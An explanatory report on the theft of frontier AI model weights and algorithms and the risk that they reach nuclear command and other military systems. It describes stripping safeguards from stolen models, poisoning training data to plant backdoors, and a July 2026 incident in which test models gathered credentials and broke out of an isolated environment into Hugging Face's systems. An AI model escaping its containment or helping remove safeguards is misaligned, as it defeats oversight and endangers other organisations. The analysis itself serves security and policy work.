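# Theft of AI models and algorithms, and the risk that they reach nuclear and other critical military systems

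## What can be stolen, and which military systems are at stake

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models and sell access to them over the internet. The models can write software, find flaws in it, and sift large amounts of text and images, which makes them useful to armed forces and intelligence services as well as businesses. Many security researchers and officials therefore fear that a hostile state will steal a leading model, and that the model will end up in weapons, military command systems or, at the extreme, the systems that control nuclear forces. Some of these steps have precedents, others are technically possible but are not publicly known to have happened, and some are conjecture.

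### Why a copy of the weights is a working model

A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called model weights. During training, software adjusts them repeatedly until the model does its task well. The weights hold what the model has learned.

The standard study of how to protect AI models comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of AI development, which are computing power, data and engineering. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful current ones in the billions. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two more things. The first is enough computers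 to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, meaning the model's layout before training, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model, whereas most of what spies steal is information that someone must still turn into a product. A factory with stolen drawings of a jet engine, for example, can take years to build the engine.

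A thief who has the weights can also use the model without the owner's supervision. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the company's computers, where the company can refuse them, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could spot and ban those users partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, contrasts theft with manipulative prompts, which may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but never give the user a fully unconstrained copy.

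Model weights take up terabytes, so they are harder to smuggle out than a document, and RAND counts their size as an advantage for the defender. A thief also gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft, while the owner goes on to train the next one.

### Four ways capability leaves its owner

Theft of a model's weights is the most complete loss a developer can suffer, but outsiders can also obtain the model's capabilities in other ways.

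A spy can also steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build a model. These are held in code, in documents and in people's heads. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights because it is much smaller and many more employees need to know it. An engineer can simply memorize it. Stolen insights shorten the work of building a model, but the thief still has to obtain chips, gather data and do the training. Insights could still be more useful than weights to a state with strong laboratories of its own, because a good technique, unlike stolen weights, carries over to the next model.

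Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The new model imitates some of what the original could do, and the copier doesn't need to break in or take the original's weights. It becomes adversarial distillation when someone does it on a large scale through access that the owner has not authorised. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data on which Chinese models train. The report argues for countermeasures, so "much" is one side's estimate of a disputed quantity.

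Finally, a developer can release an open-weight model, publishing its weights for anyone to download. The House committee regards such releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Chinese company Moonshot has said its open-weight Kimi K3 is behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but at frontier level in some categories. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model on their own machines, which Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". An army can use a downloaded model just as it would a stolen one, though the downloaded model is usually weaker and every rival can have it too. How much an army would gain from theft therefore depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones.

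### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A company that can keep out an amateur hacker may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. To make such differences easier to discuss, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to withstand attacks of the class with the same number. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

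| Attackers | Who they are | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who spray attacks at no particular target | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easy | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
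| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which top states can run more than 100 a year | SL4 likely stops most of these |
| OC5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 could plausibly stop most of these; RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it |

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so the same agency may work at OC4 most of the year and at OC5 when its government gives a target top priority. A company rated SL3 can probably withstand attacks by criminals and by its own staff, but a serious attempt by a major state would probably succeed.

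### Nuclear command and the systems around it

The most serious fear concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes the system's five functions from the US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

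Most of the functions of nuclear command and control are easiest to follow as the stages of a crisis. Satellites and radars detect a launch, and staff assess what it is and where it is heading. Planners adapt the options for a response. A secure conference connects the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, with advisers. If the president gives an order, the system sends it to the crews, who carry it out. The remaining function, managing and directing the forces, goes on every day, even when there is no crisis.

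Two demands, usually called the "always/never rule" (Hays), govern the whole arrangement. The weapons must always be usable exactly as the president orders, and never usable by anyone without the president's explicit authorisation.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of many systems, so an intruder could not seize it by taking over one computer. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general. Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of the president's authority, from NC3, which provides the means to exercise it. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, but they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land.

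Many other military systems feed information into that process or could set it in motion, and a stolen model could matter to any of them:

- Targeting systems help commanders to find targets and choose what to strike. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017, uses AI to recognise objects in images.
- Intelligence analysis turns intercepted messages, pictures and reports into a judgement about what an adversary is doing.
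- Cyber operations break into networks or defend them. States have a fresh reason to want AI here: in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although ProtoThema notes that US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread.
- Missile defence tracks incoming missiles and tries to shoot them down, often with help from the sensors that also warn of a nuclear attack.
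- Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each one.

These systems could make nuclear war more likely even though they are not part of NC3. Suppose a state used an AI intelligence tool to reliably locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which the enemy counts on to survive a first strike and hit back. If the enemy lost confidence in those forces, Shanahan argues, the incentive to strike first in a crisis would grow.

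The thief's armed forces could build a stolen model into their own nuclear or other critical military systems, or use it against an opponent's, for instance to look for weaknesses in the opponent's networks.

### What has happened so far

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

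Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. But on 9 November the company said that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights, and Inc. Russia also lists weights among the compromised data. In a separate incident on 24 October, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider.

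The models were unfinished and belonged to customers of a hosting company, and nothing suggests that any was a frontier model, so this was not the theft that security officials fear. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Still, outsiders did reach weights, so it is no longer safe to say that no such breach is on record. As of early December 2026, however, there is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model.

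The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report concerned exposure to state hackers and did not describe a theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most skilled intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Fireworks took about a month to establish that ordinary criminals had reached its customers' models.

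Frontier weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as a certain case of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. It lists as an arguable case a leak involving the French company Mistral, which the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

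The LLaMA leak shows that nobody can recall weights once they are out, but it is weak evidence about espionage. Meta was already giving the files to outsiders, so the leaker did not have to defeat the kind of defences that RAND's higher levels describe. Meta also learned of the leak at once, and everyone got the model at the same time. A state would want to steal a model that its owner still guards closely, and keep it for its own use without the owner ever finding out.

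No public case is known of a stolen model inside any country's nuclear command system. States keep these systems highly secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a case quickly. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI, whether stolen or home-made, directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He expected AI to arrive less directly and called its integration into neighbouring systems "all but certain".

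## The view that theft is an urgent route into hostile armed forces

The people most alarmed about theft base their case on how valuable a frontier model would be to an army and on what states have already stolen in other industries, rather than on a known theft of such a model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner accuses American AI companies of treating security as an afterthought while they build what they expect to be a decisive technology. Heiding and Inglis (2026) made a similar case in *America's Endangered AI*, published in Foreign Affairs. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* focuses on unreleased models. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier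 AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the study of weight security, explains who would steal a model and why.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, their case runs as follows.

1. Frontier models confer military advantage, most obviously in hacking. The Cipher Brief cites a test in which a model took some 246 separate actions to break into a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Heiding and Inglis cite a real operation from 2025, in which Chinese operators turned Anthropic's models on around 30 companies, agencies and institutions.
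2. Whoever copies the weights has the whole model. Aschenbrenner compares the theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Nevo calls everything else a thief would need "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of training.
3. A thief can strip the safeguards. Further training removes the refusals built into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful.
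4. Rival states want the models and can get them. Heiding and Inglis cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. War on the Rocks names Russia's intelligence services as well.
5. Rival armed forces draw on civilian AI. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which moves technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, and Just Security warns that capabilities taken from American companies could reach military and intelligence systems that way. The Chinese military already uses open American models, according to The Cipher Brief, and would probably use stolen ones too.
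6. One theft could therefore erase a lead that cost years and billions of dollars to build.

The best-supported parts of this view are that weights can be copied and safeguards stripped. The claim that states can get the models is supported by more than a list of past hacks. Nevo asks the head of an AI company to imagine 50 employees with access to the weights, each of whom is 98% certain not to steal them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a theft is more likely than not. This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently and that any one of them could take the weights alone. Anthropic reportedly requires several people with separate keys to approve access together, a practice Heiding and Inglis want the government to encourage elsewhere.

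A catalogue of successful thefts leaves out the failures, so it cannot show how often Chinese spies succeed. Heiding and Inglis also cite Nortel, a Canadian company that lost patents and know-how to Chinese hackers in 2004 and went bankrupt in 2009, but Nortel had other troubles, including an accounting scandal. American Superconductor is their better precedent. In 2011 the Chinese firm Sinovel stole its control software for wind turbines, and later sold turbines running that software in the United States. Like model weights, the software was usable as soon as it was stolen. But it went into a commercial product, so the case does not show whether an army could absorb a stolen model as easily.

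The size of the advantage an attacker would gain from theft is also debatable. Nevo thinks it might be "years of advantage", and *AI Security Priorities* also describes it as potentially years. But The Cipher Brief reported expert estimates in 2025 that China was only seven to ten months behind. A rival that is months behind would gain only months by stealing today's model, unless the model can do something that widens the gap.

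### Theft of a model that does AI research

A stolen model normally becomes outdated because its owner keeps training new ones. Aschenbrenner is most worried about the theft of a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. A state that stole it could use thousands of copies to design the next model, even if its own laboratories had been far behind.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They call the loop an "intelligence recursion". It could end in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

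If a model made progress ten times as fast, its owner would make five years of progress in six months, while a rival without it would make six months' worth. A rival that stole the model on the first day, and had the computers to use it as heavily, would also make five years of progress. The theft would give the rival an extra four and a half years of progress, even if the stolen model was only a few months ahead of the rival's own.

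Half a cent per thousand tokens is cheap for a single user, but running thousands of artificial researchers and their experiments would require large data centres. Democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, according to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner argues that China may be able to build more data centres than the United States, and that matching American models might then be enough to win. The Cipher Brief describes another way round the shortage, which it calls "take and transfer". Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would make American export controls less effective.

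The tenfold speed-up is only illustrative, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that AI systems were beginning to accelerate their own development.

If research ability is what makes a model most worth stealing, the best targets are unreleased models, which companies use internally, sometimes to help build newer ones. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about these models than American officials do. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that stealing their weights is likely no easier, and possibly harder, than stealing those of a publicly deployed model. One possible reason, from Aschenbrenner, is that the computers that run a model for its users will probably far outnumber those that trained it, and may be less well protected.

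Aschenbrenner also values speed for safety reasons. A country one or two years ahead can spend six months making sure a dangerous model is under control. With a lead of one or two months, it would be under extreme pressure to press on. Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists the worst case among the outcomes to avoid: a state or company steals a self-improving model, uses it to build a superintelligence and loses control of it.

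Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect algorithmic insights even before model weights. He estimated that better techniques were cutting the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, two years of secret advances would be equivalent to having about ten times as many computers, and four years to about a hundred times as many. In 2024 he predicted that the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but nobody can tell from public evidence whether he was right, because a Chinese company that uses an American technique may have stolen it, worked it out from published research or invented it independently.

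His account of company security is somewhat out of date. In 2024 he pointed out that Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own scale. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were rated at or just below SL3, which suggests better defences, though probably not good enough to keep out a determined major state.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner wants to turn AI laboratories into something like secret military bases, with vetted staff, government help and data centres cut off from the internet. He accepts that this would slow research, but argues that a country is better off working at 90% of the pace and keeping its advantage than working at full pace and having rivals steal the results. He also argues that no company will accept the delay unless its competitors do too.

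Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, share much of his alarm but reject his remedy. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a state watching a rival race towards superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that neutralises a nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is also in danger. Both outcomes give the watching state a reason to disable the project, and the prospect of being disabled gives the rival a reason not to attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

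The threats would escalate in steps, starting with a state spying on a rival's staff and messages. The state might then steal weights or covertly sabotage training runs, move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb them or widen the conflict. Theft is therefore both a weapon and a danger in this scheme.

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues do not want AI projects to be invulnerable. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 because a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first, and they favour similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They also call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". They argue that it would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies, move the remaining researchers to an isolated site and alarm rivals.

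They would protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and employees who want to publish them. They worry less about theft by a rival superpower than about public release, which would let anyone use the model to make a biological weapon. To deter a superpower, they suggest that a company could announce that it has planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) in its weights. The announcement might be a bluff, but a thief could not be sure. The rest of their strategy is controls on chips and competition in chip manufacturing, drones and military use of AI.

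The weak point is that states must be able to see what their rivals are doing and to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Theft makes matters worse because bombing a data centre does not destroy a copy of the weights that has already left it. A spy who breaks into a laboratory to check what it is building can also steal the designs, so the owner has no good way to distinguish monitoring from theft.

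### The Soviet atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the favourite precedent of those who want tighter security. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium design on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on a rather detailed description of that design, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Fuchs also explained problems with plutonium that Soviet physicists, who had no samples, had been unable to discover.

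American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb as early as 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build one if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates, and that Groves seems not to have considered espionage. A company that feels sure of its lead over foreign rivals could also be failing to consider theft.

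Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets are modest. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions about two years, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives one to two years. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can work out a reliable figure, because the Soviets repeated all the research themselves. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

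The designs saved so little time because most of the Soviets' work was finding uranium and turning it into material for a bomb. According to Gordin, Groves's organisation then controlled 97% of the world's known uranium supply. In 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, at least half of them in mining and prospecting. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Holloway, their scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also a year.

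Mistrust also slowed the Soviet bomb project. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 but went unused, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested ideas in seminars and let them do the research, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). An army that receives stolen model weights might be just as wary, especially if the owner has hinted that they contain backdoors.

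Aschenbrenner prefers an earlier example, from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the project. But Holloway offers other explanations for the German failure: the scientists were divided, and their leading figure, Werner Heisenberg, asked for very little money and may not have been eager to build a bomb.

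The Soviet case closely resembles the theft of algorithmic insights, because the thief learns the method but still needs able scientists and a scarce material, now chips instead of uranium. It is a poor match for the theft of weights, and the difference should worry the owner, because the thief gets the finished product and skips the stage that delayed the Soviets.

A stolen hacking model loses value once the defender has a better one, whereas a copy of the 1945 bomb could still have destroyed a city ten years later, whatever the Americans had built since. Nevo accepts that this loss matters in a contest between states, but it matters much less to someone who wants to do a single terrible thing with the model.

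## The views that the main danger lies elsewhere

Some critics of the urgent case think rivals can build, hire or download most of what they might steal. Others think an army would struggle to use a stolen model. Still others worry more about the AI that armed forces openly buy from companies at home, or about what would happen if those companies worked in secret.

### Rivals may not need to steal

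In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that shook financial markets and American confidence. Johnston and Zegart examined its researchers' backgrounds in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. More than half of the researchers never left China for their schooling, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a brief on the same study. The 31 members of the "key team" were also experienced, with an average of more than 1,500 citations each.

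DeepSeek also gained, legally, from American training. In an update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart counted 80 researchers with some US affiliation. They are the most cited people in the group, and most of them now work in China. Securing a data centre does not stop scientists from going home with what they have learned. Johnston and Zegart argue that American policy concentrates on computing and export controls and neglects the competition for talent.

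A laboratory with good staff can also make much of its own progress. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copying another model's answers mostly provides a starting point. The big gains come later, through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Here the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programs, and rewards it for getting them right. The model learns from its own attempts, so another company's answers don't help at this stage and can do harm.

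Chinese developers also differ in how much they need to copy. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent companies distil because they are short of good data, whereas laboratories inside large technology groups can use data from their group's other businesses.

Armies can also download the models they need. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, discusses British and American government tests of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. The testers found that it could break all the way through a simulated company network without human help, though far less often than the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* reports that Chinese military analysts have claimed DeepSeek's models can already perform many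 military functions.

Some in China see the American complaints as political. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute over distillation as an extension of an older narrative about Chinese theft, and predicts that it will lead to sanctions and export controls aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

This objection is weakest on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was larger still. Clever researchers can make up for some of this gap, but the gap is also a reason to steal, because stolen weights would let a laboratory skip a training run it cannot afford. Talent does not remove the motive either, because it takes skilled people to use what is stolen, as Soviet physicists did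 with the atomic secrets they received.

### Stolen designs and working weapons

A stolen model is useful to an army only if the army can turn it into a working system that its people trust. Researchers call this ability absorption. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that absorbing foreign military technology has become much harder over the past 150 years, and that cyber espionage has not reversed the trend.

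Many scholars of international relations assume that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to invent. Gilli and Gilli think this holds only if the copier already has the laboratories, factories and skilled people to use foreign know-how, and if that know-how is easy to transfer. As weapons have become more complex, both conditions have become less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Its software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Any part can interfere with the others, and tiny faults matter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

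Much of the knowledge of how to avoid such faults is tacit: experienced people have it but cannot fully write it down. A hacker who copies every document still does not get it. Even the country that invented something can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to make the material again.

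Tools can be as hard to copy as experience. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy at first ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

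China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers broke into Pentagon servers and accessed some 50 terabytes of data, including the fighters' designs. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western firms and, between 2010 and 2015, spent about $22 billion on developing an engine. Yet its J-20 fighter, begun in the late 1990s, entered service only in 2017. It had weaker engines than its designers intended, and Gilli and Gilli judged it easier to detect than the F-22. It was still expensive, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, compared with about $143 million for the F-22.

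In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the two researchers said political scientists had objected that a determined state will find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that China had been working on such engines since the 1980s and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

That evidence is now dated. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of an aircraft whose exhausts match those of China's new WS-15 engine, according to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* estimates that the engine may give the J-20A more thrust than the F-22 has. FlightGlobal's *China surges production capacity for J-20 and J-35 stealth fighters* estimates that China may be building 100 to 120 J-20s a year. At that rate it would take about two years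 to match the 194 F-22s that the United States bought. Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35*, argues that espionage and leaks from American suppliers are now helping China with a second stealth fighter, the J-35.

China caught up on engines, or nearly, about two decades after the F-22 entered service. Gilli and Gilli argued only that copying would not be quick or cheap, not that China was bound to fail. For AI, the delay matters more than the eventual success. If an army took even two years to absorb a stolen model, the model's owner would have replaced it long before then.

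The evidence about manufacturing has little bearing on stolen weights, because weights are a finished product rather than a blueprint. Copying a model requires no castings or milling machines, and the weights already incorporate whatever unwritten skill the developers used in training. The evidence applies much better to stolen algorithmic insights.

Fitting parts together remains a problem. Andrea Gilli told Gady that an American component designed for an American aircraft could cause unexpected trouble among Chinese parts. A stolen model would be a similar component in a targeting or missile defence system. An army using it would have to connect it to its own sensors and networks, test it and train people to use it. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that gunpowder and aviation, too, transformed war only along with major changes in the systems around them. Hacking is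 the likely exception, because a model that breaks into networks needs little more than computers and a connection. An intelligence service could probably use such a model soon after stealing it.

In 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz left open how quickly military uses of AI would spread. They might spread quickly and give pioneers little advantage, because private companies drive AI development. Or commercial AI might prove hard to adapt for military use, which would favour the existing powers. Horowitz counts China among those powers, so this difficulty alone would not protect the United States from the rival it worries about most.

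### The AI that armed forces buy for themselves

An army can do harm with AI that it has bought legally. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the policy debate is preoccupied with whether AI might one day help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It calls for more attention to how armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Meredith Whittaker at the messaging service Signal.

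Their main example is the Israeli army's use in Gaza of three systems named Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. These relied on personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues hold that their faulty predictions contributed to many civilian deaths. None of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind products such as ChatGPT, but companies were already offering foundation models for similar work. One contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources, which can contain rumours and deliberate deception. Khlaaf and colleagues hold that nobody had shown such models were accurate enough for life-and-death decisions.

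Models have become far more capable since 2024, but their reliability has not improved as much. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic's model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also invented results, so the hackers had to check its findings by hand, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Such errors are more dangerous in military targeting than in hacking, because a hacker can try a false password and move on, while an officer may not find out that a target is false until after the strike.

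Personal data raises a problem that better models will not solve. Companies train their models on data from the web and from data brokers, some of it about identifiable people. An adversary could use a model to identify and track them, and can sometimes recover parts of the training data just by questioning the model. A government can forbid the sale of a database, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model. Attempts to do so, known as "unlearning", can even help an attacker reconstruct what the developer tried to delete. A 2024 American order restricted the transfer of bulk personal data to hostile countries, but did not cover models trained on that data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to remove personal data before training.

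Armed forces that adopt civilian models also take on their weaknesses. An enemy could give a model a backdoor by planting material on web pages that a company later collects for training. People who label data or grade a model's answers could do the same. Military engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, which commercial models lack. An enemy can also practise attacks on the public version of a model and then try them on the military one. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and did not recommend them for operations. Separate military models might help, but they would still make mistakes.

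Khlaaf and colleagues go further and call the debate about publishing weights futile, because attackers can extract a model's training data and parts of the model itself just by using it. This overstates the case, because an attacker who has all the weights can study the model in private and design a white-box attack, one that exploits full knowledge of how the model works. If armed forces do rely on commercial models, stealing those models becomes more worthwhile, so the argument is a reason to guard the weights as well as to keep the models out of weapons.

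Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also raise concerns about armies' own AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point to partnerships between arms manufacturers and AI companies, and to a Pentagon plan to connect its command networks, including nuclear command. The plan relies on AI to sift incoming information. They cite simulated crises in which models escalated.

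An accident in July 2026 showed that a powerful model can get into someone else's systems even if nobody has stolen it. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the test, and conclude that much of the near-term danger lies in how organisations deploy and contain their models. An army that stole a model would face the same danger, and would have no help from the developer.

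### The case against secrecy

The heavy secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants would slow the work, and it could also keep outsiders from checking dangerous systems, give a few people great power and make rivals hurry.

Outside scrutiny has a precedent in nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI has no such agreed limit. They argue that companies and AI safety organisations set their own, often in ways that are "opaque and unaccountable", and use the race with China to justify lower standards. This could make military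 systems easier for China to attack.

Khlaaf and West criticise the rush to adopt military AI rather than the protection of model weights, but secrecy would make the problem they describe harder to correct. Models can still be tested for risks when their weights are secret. Government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off, without anyone having to publish the closed models' weights. If companies restricted outside access, academics, journalists and foreign governments would be more likely to lose it than those testers.

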